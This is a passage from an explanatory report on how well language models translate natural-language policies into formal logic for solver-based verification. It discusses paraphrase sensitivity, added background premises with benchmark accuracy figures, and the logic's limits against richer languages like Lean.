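Wording can lead a model to give one concept two symbols, treat an irrelevant sentence as a premise or miss a negation. Current models write well-formed formulas far more reliably than the models in the robustness tests did. But Gemma 4 scored high on the corrected FOLIO and MALLS sentences in a test that supplied the symbols, and paraphrasing causes trouble mainly when a model has to choose them. Some text is also ambiguous, and a better model cannot know which reading a company intended.

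The effect of missing background knowledge is easier to measure, because FoVer was tested with and without a step in which the model adds unstated premises. Pei and colleagues found that this step raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on FOLIO from 71.9% to 75.9%. In checking a model's reasoning on StrategyQA, a set of loosely worded questions, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 68.3%, still below the 75.8% that Claude reached without a solver. On ProofWriter, where the text already supplies every premise, the step lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 91.0% because fewer programs ran. Newer models can supply more facts, but not an airline's unwritten conventions.

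The logic itself lacks some constructions, such as those needed for the exceptions in Ryanair's policy or for rules about several people at once in the AWS service. A stronger model can't overcome this without using a richer language, such as Lean, in which models already write long proofs. No one has tested whether these models can translate a contract into such a language as reliably as they prove theorems in it. No one appears to have repeated the tests with irrelevant sentences, new nouns or implicit events on the strongest models of late 2026 either.
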